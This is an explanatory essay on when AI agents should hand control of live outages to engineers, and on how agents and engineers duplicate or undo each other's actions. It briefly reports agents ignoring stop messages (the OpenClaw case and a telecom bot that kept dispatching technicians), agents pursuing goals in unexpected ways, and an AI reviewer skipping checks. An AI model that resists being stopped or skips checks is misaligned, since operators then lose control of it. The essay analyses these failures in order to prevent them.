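"Intervention or handoff failure" accounts for 42 of the 695 incidents, about 6%. In these incidents, somebody recognised a problem and tried to stop or override the agent, escalate, or transfer the task to a person, but did not regain control. The low-autonomy cases mostly involved a chatbot that continued after the user objected. The high-autonomy cases include the OpenClaw case, in which the agent ignored stop messages, and one in which an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

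All of these examples are failed attempts to stop something, unlike the shift change at Continental Express, where people passed on a task without some of the knowledge it required. The category also covers only attempts to return control to a person, so a bad handoff to an agent would appear elsewhere in the table. Grigorev's case would fit better under "failure goes undetected", because he never tried to stop the destroy command and nobody noticed the replaced state file before the next command relied on it. The figure of 42 is therefore not a count of failed handoffs, even within this collection.

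The figures also don't measure how common any failure is in practice. Wang and colleagues warn that the collections probably over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in English, and that failures caught internally by a company or noticed by nobody rarely appear. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 relevant records. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure modes looks more reliable than the counts.

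Press reports can also be wrong or disputed. Wang and colleagues' description of the Kiro outage, for example, gives the press account without Amazon's.

Neither collection records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether it needed a person's approval at any point. A study of handoffs would need those details, as well as who held control before the harm, who was supposed to take it, what they knew, and whether they had confirmed the handoff. Journalists seldom have this information. A company's own review of an incident could include it, as Grigorev's largely does.

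## When control should pass to a person

When an outage begins and no engineer is available yet, an agent with the power to act can make things worse by acting, or leave customers without service by waiting. To decide when the agent should hand over control, a company can try to estimate how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. The right time also depends on whether the person called can take over.

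### Transfer-of-control strategies

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes software assistants, each called Friday, that handled everyday arrangements for the research group's own offices at the University of Southern California. One of Friday's jobs was to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew better but might not answer if Friday asked.

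The first version of Friday learned when to ask its user, but then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. This helped, but one Friday agent reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

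Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. A strategy can also include a step, written D, that allows more time to decide but has a drawback, such as delaying the meeting by 15 minutes. For a web service, the equivalent might be taking a failing server out of use.

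Comparing strategies requires estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how likely the person is to respond at each moment, what waiting costs, and what buying time costs and gains. If the agent asks the person and takes control back at time T, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

Here P(t) is the probability density of a response at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the accumulated loss from waiting. The first term covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

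The agent should take control back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. That point may never come if the person is always equally likely to answer in the next minute and each minute of waiting does no more harm than the last, because the agent then has no more reason to act than it had at the start.

No single strategy suited every case. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they would give a talk. The later system chose its strategy to fit the situation. Over several months it made thousands of decisions, which Scerri and colleagues judged consistently sensible. Users still sometimes wanted to be sure Friday would ask them, so the researchers added constraints that its calculations could not override.

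In the model, a decision ends the matter. That is reasonable for a meeting, but a failed repair can leave the next person with a harder problem.

### A worked example

Suppose the web service is down. The engineer takes 12 minutes to arrive and then fixes the fault 95% of the time. The agent can act now and succeeds 80% of the time. A successful fix restores service immediately, and a failed attempt by either one adds 60 minutes to the outage.

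If the agent acts, the expected outage is 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes. If it waits, the expected outage is 12 + 0.05 × 60 = 15 minutes, so the agent should act.

An agent's failed repair may obscure the original fault, for example by changing settings that the engineer would have used as evidence. If a failure causes a 90-minute delay, the expected delay from acting is 18 minutes, and the agent should wait for the engineer. Waiting remains the better choice as long as a failure causes a delay of more than 75 minutes. If the delay is 60 minutes, the agent should act unless its success rate is below 75% or the engineer can arrive in under nine minutes. Palcuie's range of five to ten minutes includes that nine-minute threshold.

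An agent that plans using only the average arrival time can miss a better option. Suppose the engineer arrives after eight minutes on nine nights out of ten, but sleeps through the page on the tenth and arrives after 48. The average is still 12 minutes, but the agent could now wait eight minutes and act only if nobody has come. Scerri and colleagues write this strategy as H(8)A.

| Strategy | Expected outage if the agent's failures cost 60 minutes | Expected outage if they cost 90 minutes |
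|---|---|---|
| The agent acts at once | 12 | 18 |
| The agent waits for the engineer | 15 | 15 |
| The agent waits eight minutes, then acts if alone | 11.9 | 12.5 |

The time limit helps because it lets the agent infer something from silence. If the engineer has not answered after eight minutes, they are probably asleep and another 40 minutes away.

An agent should still wait before taking some actions. At that point, waiting adds an expected 43 minutes, so an agent with an 80% chance of success should act only if failure would do less harm than a 215-minute delay. A server restart would normally pass this test, but a failover that could lose customers' data might not. A company could estimate most of these figures from its own records, though the extra harm from a confusing failure would be hard to measure.

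### Errors that come in clusters

Repairing a service usually takes several steps, and an early mistake can cause errors in later ones. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a long project that can switch between two arrangements. In one, a person directs the work with AI help and decides how much effort to put into checking. In the other, the agent works alone with a small automatic safeguard.

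Yan and colleagues' central assumption is that errors cluster. In their model, each error raises the rate of further errors above a baseline, and this effect fades with time. To test this, they labelled errors in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents. A model that included the effect of earlier errors predicted errors in 78 held-out sessions better than one that did not. A second dataset of 950 test runs gave a similar result. The 78 sessions contained only 52 errors, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory, so it is modest evidence for clustering.

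The model also assumes that the person sees each error as soon as it happens and that their checking makes one error less likely to lead to another. It includes a high penalty for using the person's time and a penalty for every handoff. The model sets how urgently to switch control, but the switch follows after a random delay, so the model doesn't cover emergency stops.

In simulations, a learned policy that moved control between the person and the agent did better than keeping either in charge throughout. The person's share of the time depended heavily on how strongly errors caused further errors. When the agent started in charge, the person had control for 0.9% of the time with this effect at half its baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed part of the cost of the person's time from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cut the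 person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%.

The percentages come from an invented project, but the reasoning applies to an outage. A recent run of errors is a reason to bring in a person even if the service looks healthy again. A failed repair should also lower the estimated chance that the agent's next attempt will work. If that chance falls from 80% to 50% while the engineer is ten minutes away, trying again takes an expected 30 minutes and waiting for the engineer takes 13.

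When handoffs were harder, the party that started kept control for longer. On a service where the agent always starts, poor handoffs could therefore keep people out of incidents they should be handling.

### Agents as first responders

In August 2026, a public disagreement began over whether agents should act or wait. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first to every alarm. Companies set their alarm thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often, so they ignore weak signals of problems that later become outages. An agent could examine far more of these signals, dismiss false alarms and fix what it can. It would page an engineer only for new problems and would include the evidence it had gathered. Tane is building a company based on this idea.

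Hochstein replied the next day. He expects such agents to resolve many incidents, but he worries about complex ones in which an agent's repair makes things worse. People would step in only after several failed attempts, perhaps because someone happened to notice the problem. They would have to understand both the original fault, which was too hard for the agent, and everything the agent had done since. They might also have to work against agents that were still trying to fix the problem, which would require a rule about whose actions take priority.

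He doubts that better models will solve this, because he expects their behaviour to become harder to predict. As evidence, he cites an OpenAI conference talk about agents that pursued their goals in ways nobody expected, causing security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Hochstein is forecasting and names no outage that has gone this way. But part of the forecast has happened in a simpler setting, at the Australian telecommunications company whose bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it.

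The worked example shows how much the timing of the page matters. The 60-minute outage for each failure assumed that the engineer was already on the way. Under Tane's plan, the engineer is still asleep when the agent fails, so each failure causes a 72-minute outage and the expected outage rises from 12 minutes to 14.4. For many services, that increase would be worth accepting to let the engineer sleep undisturbed on four nights out of five.

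Acting is better than waiting only if the agent quickly recognises that it has failed. The advantage disappears when a failure means a 75-minute outage, so the agent has three minutes to notice the failure and send the page. If it keeps trying for 20 minutes first, the expected outage is 18.4 minutes, even if its attempts do no further damage. Hochstein's objection therefore applies most strongly to an agent that decides for itself when it is stuck.

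A fixed limit would answer much of the objection. Software outside the agent could page an engineer after one failed repair, or after a few minutes without recovery, and withdraw the agent's write access when the engineer joins. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder to failures in the company's systems for testing and releasing code. Claude uses a written file of criteria to decide whether to page someone or leave an alert until morning. A rule might cover an error rate that stays above 2% for more than five minutes. Claude still has to apply the rule, but a person can read the file and know roughly when to expect a page.

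Tane's plan is also less drastic in places than its title suggests. Some of its repairs are proposed code changes that an engineer approves or rejects. He advises companies to start by giving an agent read access and having it investigate their noisiest alert for two weeks, while they count how often an engineer reaches a conclusion the agent did not. That trial would measure how good the agent's diagnoses are, but not how much damage it does when it acts on a wrong one, which is the figure that reverses the answer in the worked example.

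### Lost practice

Both sides assume the engineer who eventually arrives will be competent. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) recommends transfer-of-control strategies for today's agents, but warns that escalation is ineffective if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to respond.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how operators lose the expertise they need to take over from automation. It deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. After years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced at controlling it. Operators usually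 have to take over because something is wrong, so they then need more skill than usual.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. For example, an agent that restarted a leaking program every hour would hide the leak from the engineer until restarting no longer helped.

*AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?* (Bird, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to on-call work. If agents resolve the easy incidents, engineers lose the routine practice that taught them how the system behaves. Bird works for PagerDuty, which sells such an agent, and gives no measurements of engineers' skills. However, experiments in other fields support the argument. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of 18 experiments in which more automation went with worse performance when the automation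 failed.

This exposes a weakness in deciding each incident separately, because letting the agent act can be the right choice every night and still leave the company worse off. Suppose that after two years the engineer fixes only 80% of faults, and that recovering from a failed fix takes 80 minutes instead of 60. The expected outage is now 28 minutes if the agent waits and 16 if it acts. The advantage of letting the agent act is larger than before, yet the expected outage has grown from 12 minutes to 16.

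Bainbridge suggests giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She says training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses to particular faults, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. In her view, the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Bird says incident response has nothing as good as a flight simulator and proposes rehearsing with records of past incidents.

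An on-call team could also reserve some minor incidents for the engineer and give the agent read-only access during them. Using the original figures, this would add three minutes of expected outage per incident, which seems reasonable for the sake of practice if the service can tolerate it.

### How long drivers need

Even a skilled person needs time to understand what is happening. Bainbridge reports that plant operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately must act on much less information.

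Experiments with drivers have measured this delay on a smaller scale. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers either to monitor an automated car or to read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over in a non-emergency. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes the work as simulator research and reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. The researchers want designers to allow for the whole range of times, not just the average.

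Later evidence supports that advice. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, including an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority need much longer, and the seven-second warning common in experiments may be too short for them. A very long warning can also fail, because drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

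Liang and colleagues measure takeover time only up to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake, but controlling the car well takes longer. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off after every six minutes of use on one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds on another. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at 70 miles per hour.

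After roughly the first ten seconds, steering was steadier on the drive where the automation switched off at regular intervals. Merat and colleagues attribute this to predictability, but on the other drive the automation switched off when people were distracted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of predictability from that of distraction.

These times don't transfer to web services, where an engineer may need several minutes to reach a computer, but there is probably still a gap between starting to act and having proper control. The 12 minutes in the worked example should therefore run until the engineer understands the outage well enough to repair it. If that takes 25 minutes, waiting takes an expected 28 minutes. This greatly strengthens the case both for letting the agent try first and for paging the engineer at the start, since a late page would add those 25 minutes to every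 failure.

### Watching an agent work

Having a person watch from the beginning would seem to remove the delay. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people supervise an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recordings. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement.

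Participants mostly reacted when the agent did something unexpected, and otherwise accepted its choices. They reported no awareness of a manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen.

Yet participants avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, did equally well on four, and did worse on two. With the pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80%. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to caution, because people often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't identified the trick.

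However, stopping a purchase is easier than taking over during an outage. A shopper can abandon the website, but an engineer who stops the agent still has to repair the service. The study shows that watching can help people veto an action, but not that it prepares them to take control, because the participants never had to finish a task that the agent had begun.

The narrowed attention is a greater concern during an outage, because the cause may lie in a part of the system the agent has not examined. Thirteen participants also said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. An engineer joining an incident could look at the service's main graphs for a minute before reading the agent's diagnosis, to form an independent view of where the fault might be.

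## Actions done twice and actions nobody takes

At 2:10 a.m. the engineer and the agent both see that the service has ten servers and needs 15. Both add servers if each assumes the other is busy with something else, and neither does if each assumes the other is already adding them. The duplication requires an authority overlap, while the omission is the kind of authority gap in which each party leaves the action to the other. Both happen because each party has to guess what the other is doing. Telling both to show more initiative would therefore reduce omissions but increase duplication, and telling both to hold back would do the reverse.

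### Ten servers, then 20, then ten again

Suppose each server comfortably handles 100 requests a second and 1,500 arrive. New servers take about five minutes to start and show up in the load figures.

| Time | Event | Working servers | Requests per server per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | The agent adds five servers | 10 | 150 |
| 2:12 | The engineer adds five servers | 10 | 150 |
| 2:17 | The last new servers start work | 20 | 75 |
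| 2:20 | Each party removes five servers | 10 | 150 |

At 2:20 both parties see that the service has five more servers than it needs, and that the extra servers are costing money and taking up database connections. Each party removes five within the same minute, before the load figures reflect either removal. The service is back at ten servers and failing, although every command would have been right if only one party had given it.

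An engineer working alone faces the same five-minute delay but remembers ordering five servers and doesn't order them again. When two parties work separately, each allows for the servers it has ordered itself but not for the other's. The longer the delay, the more likely they are to collide. If each acts at a random moment within the same ten minutes, and a change takes d minutes to show, the chance that the second party acts before seeing the first party's change is

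1 − (1 − d/10)².

That is 75% for a five-minute delay and 19% for a one-minute delay.

The swings don't die out by themselves either. If the service is e servers short and each party corrects the whole shortage, the new shortage is e − 2e = −e, a surplus of the same size. If a third party, such as automatic scaling software, corrected in the same way, the new shortage would be e − 3e = −2e, and the swings would double each time. The engineer and the agent could agree to correct half the shortage each, but if one of them then did nothing, the service would get only two or three of the five servers it needed.

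The delay between an action and its effect also hides the fact that nobody acted. If nobody orders servers at 2:10, the load figures at 2:14 look the same as if someone had, so the operator and the agent both have reason to keep waiting for the other's order to take effect. They could find out sooner by checking the service's configuration, which normally shows the number of servers ordered as soon as somebody orders them.

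### Deliberate redundancy

Having two parties do the same job is sometimes a good idea. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who notices 80% of hazards working alongside an AI system that notices 60%. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of hazards, so together they catch 92%. But if the AI system notices only hazards that the person also notices, the pair catches only 80%. An engineer and an agent that both rely on the same faulty graph would be in roughly this position.

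An engineer and an agent can usefully diagnose the same outage separately, because only one of them has to find the fault and it does no harm if both do. They shouldn't both carry out the repair, because the effects of some actions, such as adding servers, add up. For actions that change the service, somebody has to decide in advance what should happen if both act.

Coding agents duplicate a good deal of work, apparently without anyone having planned it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 of the agents' rejected pull requests, which are proposed changes that a program's maintainers can accept or refuse. In 142 cases, a maintainer pointed to another pull request that already contained the work. The study doesn't report how many of those other requests came from people. Some of the 142 also weren't independent repeats. For example, a maintainer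 closed one because another request had combined several changes.

The maintainers could simply close a duplicate before it took effect. A command to a live service often has no such stage.

### Idempotent actions

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Many commands that are harmful to repeat can be made idempotent by specifying the final state instead of the change.

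| Purpose | Harmful to repeat | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| Add capacity | Add five servers | Set the number of servers to 15 |
| Undo a release | Go back one release | Install release 41 |
| Replace a failing database | Switch to the other database | Make database B the main one |

If both parties had used the idempotent command at 2:10, the service would have ended up with 15 servers. An idempotent command helps more with the database, because switching twice would return the service to the failing database.

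Restarting a server can't be made idempotent, because every restart interrupts whatever the server is doing. Adding a condition to the instruction, such as "restart server 4 unless it has restarted since 2:05", can prevent a duplicate restart.

Idempotence doesn't help if the engineer and the agent want different results. If the engineer sets the number of servers to 15 and the agent sets it to 12, the later command overrides the earlier one. A delayed repeat can also do harm. If traffic rises and the engineer raises the number to 20, a late copy of "set it to 15" would remove five servers the service needs.

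A conditional command such as "set it to 15 if it is still ten" prevents both problems. Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used this method with groups of agents. An agent could read the shared state freely, but its update failed if the state had changed since the agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust than the locks Cursor had tried first. The drawback is that a party whose command fails has to check the state and decide again.

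Many systems also give each request a unique number and ignore any repeat of that number. This catches the duplicate when an agent resends its own command after a timeout. It wouldn't catch the duplication at 2:10, because the engineer's command and the agent's would have different numbers.

### Less attention beside a machine

An agent can leave work undone because it mistakes a sign of someone else's activity for finished work. Monperrus, a software researcher, describes such a fault in the code editor Antigravity. While an agent is writing a new file, the editor's autosave may store an empty version first. The agent then finds that the file exists and skips the rest of the writing, so the content is lost. During an outage, the ticket comment "adding servers" could similarly mislead an engineer or an agent if its writer never sent the command.

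People can also do a task less well because a machine has already done it. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except in a small window that the students moved around, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. One group worked alone. The other double-checked the work of a robot arm, whose supposed findings were marked in red. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 images but missed five of the 24 in the last 80.

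Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet the two groups searched about the same area, took about the same time, and rated their own effort and sense of responsibility similarly high. Cymek and colleagues think the second group kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an engineer could review an agent's work with the same reduced attention, and the activity log would still look normal.

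The result is only suggestive. Cymek and colleagues had predicted a smaller search area and shorter times, but found neither. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the result would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level in a two-sided test. The students working alone had spent three-quarters of the session finding defects without help, so they may have been better practised.

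Double-checking was still worthwhile. In the last block, the 19 defects the robot found and the 3.3 the students added make up about 93% of the total, assuming nobody removed a correct mark. People working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment. If the students checking the robot's work had been as good at finding defects as the people working alone, the combined figure would have been about 97%.

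Research on AI systems from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could edit the same workspace. People working with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more work. But they produced 50% more advertisements per person, with better text and worse images, so editing less themselves didn't generally mean leaving work undone.

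In a smaller study, *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026), seven groups of four people brainstormed with a chatbot. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend their own ideas, and the researchers concluded that AI doesn't inherently make people slack off.

Trust probably explains some of the variation. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, checked the system's work at first but said that once it was clearly doing well, "I become mindless." Another grew careful again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. People who distrust a machine may do too much. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people who shared the controls with an AI teammate made more control movements than people in all-human teams, and this hurt the team's performance.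 The researchers think these people were compensating for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings.

AI agents can also check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check briefs that another AI system had drafted from company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The study tested only one model, with explicit costs, but it suggests that a note such as "the engineer has already checked this" could make an agent skip a check that the service needs.

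Lijo also models why this sort of neglect is easy to miss. Suppose finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average. A reviewer who thinks the work is m times more reliable than it is will check for less time and let through m times as many errors. Provided the reviewer still does some checking, the total loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per task, including the time somebody later spends dealing with the errors. With κ = 5 and m = 10, the reviewer seems to save about 12 minutes, but the overall loss is 33.5 minutes. The reviewer sees the saving at once, while the loss may fall on somebody else.

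### One team makes the changes

The simplest remedy for duplication is to let only one party change the system. In Google's chapter on managing incidents, only the operations team may do so, and an invented story shows why. Mary, the on-call engineer, is working on a spreading outage when a colleague she has woken calls a third engineer, Malcolm, without telling her. Malcolm deploys a change he is sure will help, and the servers restart with it and crash. In the chapter's well-run version of the same outage, people who join must put the work Mary assigns first and tell her about anything else they do.

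The rule doesn't settle the 2 a.m. example by itself, because the engineer and the agent could both belong to the operations team. The company would also have to decide which one can make changes at a given time, while the other only investigates and proposes. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) describes a shared text editor built with this division. Its agents could add comments but never edit the text. Thirty people in 14 teams used it for a week, but the study didn't measure duplicated work.

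Under the single-team rule, as with read-only access, a repair that the agent has ready must wait for the engineer. The rule prevents duplicate actions, but nobody acts if the designated party is asleep, stuck or unaware that it is the designated party. The rule therefore needs a named substitute and a time limit.

### A shared list of tasks

If operators and agents can both make changes, each needs to know what the other has started. A shared list can show who has claimed each task, and it should also show what is finished and what has failed. In Google's account of a well-run outage, Mary finds that going back to the old release doesn't help, and her colleagues record this in the incident document. Otherwise, someone joining later might try it again.

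In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) compared these kinds of information in a simulation. Thirty-two simple programs chose tasks from a common pool under three arrangements. In the second, a program had to lock a task before working on it. In the third, it could also see which tasks the others had finished.

| Arrangement | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks completed per round |
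|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

Locks alone reduced repetition only a little because they stop two programs from doing a task at the same time, but don't stop one from repeating it after the other has finished. The programs followed fixed rules and the tasks were abstract, so the percentages won't carry over to engineers and AI agents. Sarkar was also testing his own coordination tool. But the same problem should arise for anyone who sees a lock disappear and can't tell whether the work is finished.

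A list can itself cause omissions. A task the agent has claimed and then abandoned is in some ways worse than an unclaimed one, because the engineer will leave it alone. Claims should therefore expire unless renewed, so that abandoned tasks return to the list.

Someone also has to take the unwanted tasks. When Cursor gave its agents equal status and let them choose their own work, they made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard problems. Lin reports that having some agents create tasks and others carry them out solved most of this. In an outage, the incident commander can assign any unclaimed tasks.

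Keeping a list takes effort when the engineer has little to spare. The gateway through which both parties act could save much of that effort by recording each command as it goes through. The engineer would still have to enter intentions, such as "about to add servers", by hand.

### Locks, leases and tokens

A lock gives one party exclusive use of something until that party releases it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used a simple version with 16 AI agents, which claimed tasks by writing small files to a shared folder. This worked while there were many separate tasks. But compiling the Linux kernel was effectively one huge task, so the agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by changing the tests so that each agent worked on different files. The work of fixing an outage with a single cause may be just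 as hard to divide.

Locks can also waste a lot of time. Cursor's agents held them too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents ended up doing the work of two or three. Two parties in an outage would spend less time waiting for each other than 20 would. Some of Cursor's agents also changed the shared file without taking the lock, so software should enforce it.

A lease is a lock that expires, so a crashed agent can't hold it forever. But a party may keep working after its lease expires. Kleppmann (2016) explains this danger and a remedy in distributed computer systems. In the 2 a.m. example, they work as follows.

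The agent takes a five-minute lease on the number of servers, and the lock service gives it token 33. The agent's software then stalls, perhaps while waiting for the model to reply. The lease expires, and the engineer takes a new one with token 34 and sets the number of servers to 15. When the agent's software recovers, it sends "add five" with token 33. The server control system has already accepted a command with token 34, so it rejects the agent's command. Without tokens, it would add the five servers, making 20.

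Checking the time before sending a command isn't enough, because the agent can stall between the check and the command. The network can also delay a command. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late. Some agents are also poor at keeping track of time. Carlini found that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't tell the time and would spend hours running tests if left alone.

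Kleppmann's method leaves a small gap. The system rejects token 33 only after it has processed a command with token 34, so the agent's late command would still succeed if it arrived after the engineer took the lease but before the engineer's first command. A gateway that issued the tokens itself could prevent this by rejecting token 33 as soon as it issued token 34.

If a lease is too long, the engineer may have to wait for a crashed agent's lease to expire while customers have no service. If it is too short, either party may lose it halfway through a repair, and an engineer who pauses to think may find that the next command fails. The gateway could renew a lease automatically while its holder is active. Separate leases for the servers and the database would also reduce waiting.

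Kleppmann advises asking what would happen if a lock failed. If the failure would only waste some work, as when the engineer and the agent both search the same logs, a simple lock or a shared list is enough. Tokens are worth adding for actions such as a failover, where a late command could lose data.

Even a perfect lease controls only new commands. If the agent orders five more servers and its lease then expires, the engineer can take over while those servers are still starting and see only the ten already running. The gateway therefore has to show the new holder which commands are still in progress.

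## Actions that cancel each other

Tokens and leases can stop the engineer and the agent from changing the number of servers at the same time, but not from undoing each other's changes later. Undoing a change can be useful, as when an engineer reverses an agent's harmful rollback. It is a failure when whoever undoes the change doesn't know why it was made, or when nobody has decided whose goal takes priority.

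### Conflicting targets and mistaken repairs

Some actions cancel each other because the operator and the agent have conflicting targets. Suppose the engineer sets the number of servers to 15 to keep the service fast, and the agent, which has been told to limit spending, sets it to 12. This can happen even when each knows exactly what the other did and why.

Other cancellations are mistaken repairs, in which the parties share a goal but one treats the other's change as a fault. For example, the engineer and the agent are both trying to keep the service healthy. The engineer takes server 4 out of use because it is corrupting data. The agent finds nine servers in use where there should be ten, and puts server 4 back.

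One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the cancelling would stop if each party knew what the other knew. The agent would have no reason to restore server 4 once it learned about the corrupted data. But explaining the spending limit to the engineer wouldn't settle how many servers to run, because someone would still have to choose between speed and cost.

In either case, a party that sees its change disappear may make it again. The outcome then depends on who acts more often rather than on who is right.

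### Software that restores a declared state

Some widely used operations software can undo an engineer's deliberate changes while repairing accidental damage. An engineer writes a file that declares how the system should be, such as ten servers running release 41. The software periodically compares the system with the file and corrects any difference. This repairs a lot of accidental damage without anyone having to notice it, but the software does not distinguish differences caused by a crash from those made by an engineer. If the engineer raises the number of servers to 15 by hand without updating the file, the software returns it to ten at the next comparison.

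The software's target is whatever the file contains, but the file only records what somebody wanted when they last edited it. The person who wrote "ten" would probably agree that the service now needs 15, so this is arguably not a conflict of targets.

LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) demonstrates the problem in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. A file declares three copies of a program, and a command simulating automatic scaling raises the number to five. When somebody applies the same file again, the number drops to three without a warning. The usual command for applying a file compares it with the live system and with a stored copy of the last file applied. The scaling command changed only the live system, so the stored copy still contains the number three, and the comparison doesn't show that anyone chose five.

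The cause can be hard to recognise because the software does not act immediately. If it runs every 30 minutes, a manual change made at a random moment lasts 15 minutes on average. The engineer may check the change after five minutes, find that it works, and move on. A 20-minute job that depends on the change and starts right after it has a two-in-three chance of being interrupted.

The engineer can avoid this by editing the file or pausing the software before changing the system. That takes longer, so it is tempting to skip at 2 a.m. An AI agent whose runbook specifies ten servers could make the same mistaken repair. However, if the engineer wrote a note explaining the choice of 15, an agent can read it.

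### The Reddit outage

On 11 August 2016, a mistaken repair took down Reddit, the discussion site. Its engineers were moving the last part of the site, a store of shared records called ZooKeeper, to a new network at Amazon's cloud service. A small program on each server registered that server in ZooKeeper. Software called the autoscaler used these records to judge which servers were healthy, and it added and removed servers as traffic changed.

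Neil Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure development team, set out the plan in the slides of his talk *Reddit's Architecture* (2017).

| Planned step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start a new ZooKeeper | Done |
| Stop the autoscaler | Done by hand |
| Point every server at the new ZooKeeper | About a third done when the autoscaler came back on |
| Point the autoscaler at the new ZooKeeper | Not reached |
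| Restart the autoscaler | Already running, too early |
| "Nobody knows anything happened" | The site went down |

The transcript of the talk, *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*, explains what went wrong during the third step. Reddit ran Puppet, a program that restores each server's declared configuration, every half hour. Puppet found that the autoscaler was not running and restarted it. The autoscaler was still reading the old ZooKeeper, so it treated every server that had moved to the new one as unhealthy and shut it down. Reddit lost about a third of its servers. This took 16 seconds, according to Reddit's post-mortem, quoted in BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*.

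Puppet and the autoscaler each made a mistaken repair. Puppet treated the stopped autoscaler as a fault, and the autoscaler treated the moved servers as failures. The engineers had made both changes on purpose, and had stopped the autoscaler to keep it from interfering with the move.

The engineers soon understood the cause, but the lost servers included many caches, which keep copies of frequently used data. The replacement caches started empty, so the databases received far more requests than they could handle. BYU-SE reports an hour and a half offline and another hour and a half of slow service. The Register reported that the engineers had switched off ZooKeeper itself and that the package system switched it back on, but Williams and the post-mortem, which are closer to the events, both identify the autoscaler instead.

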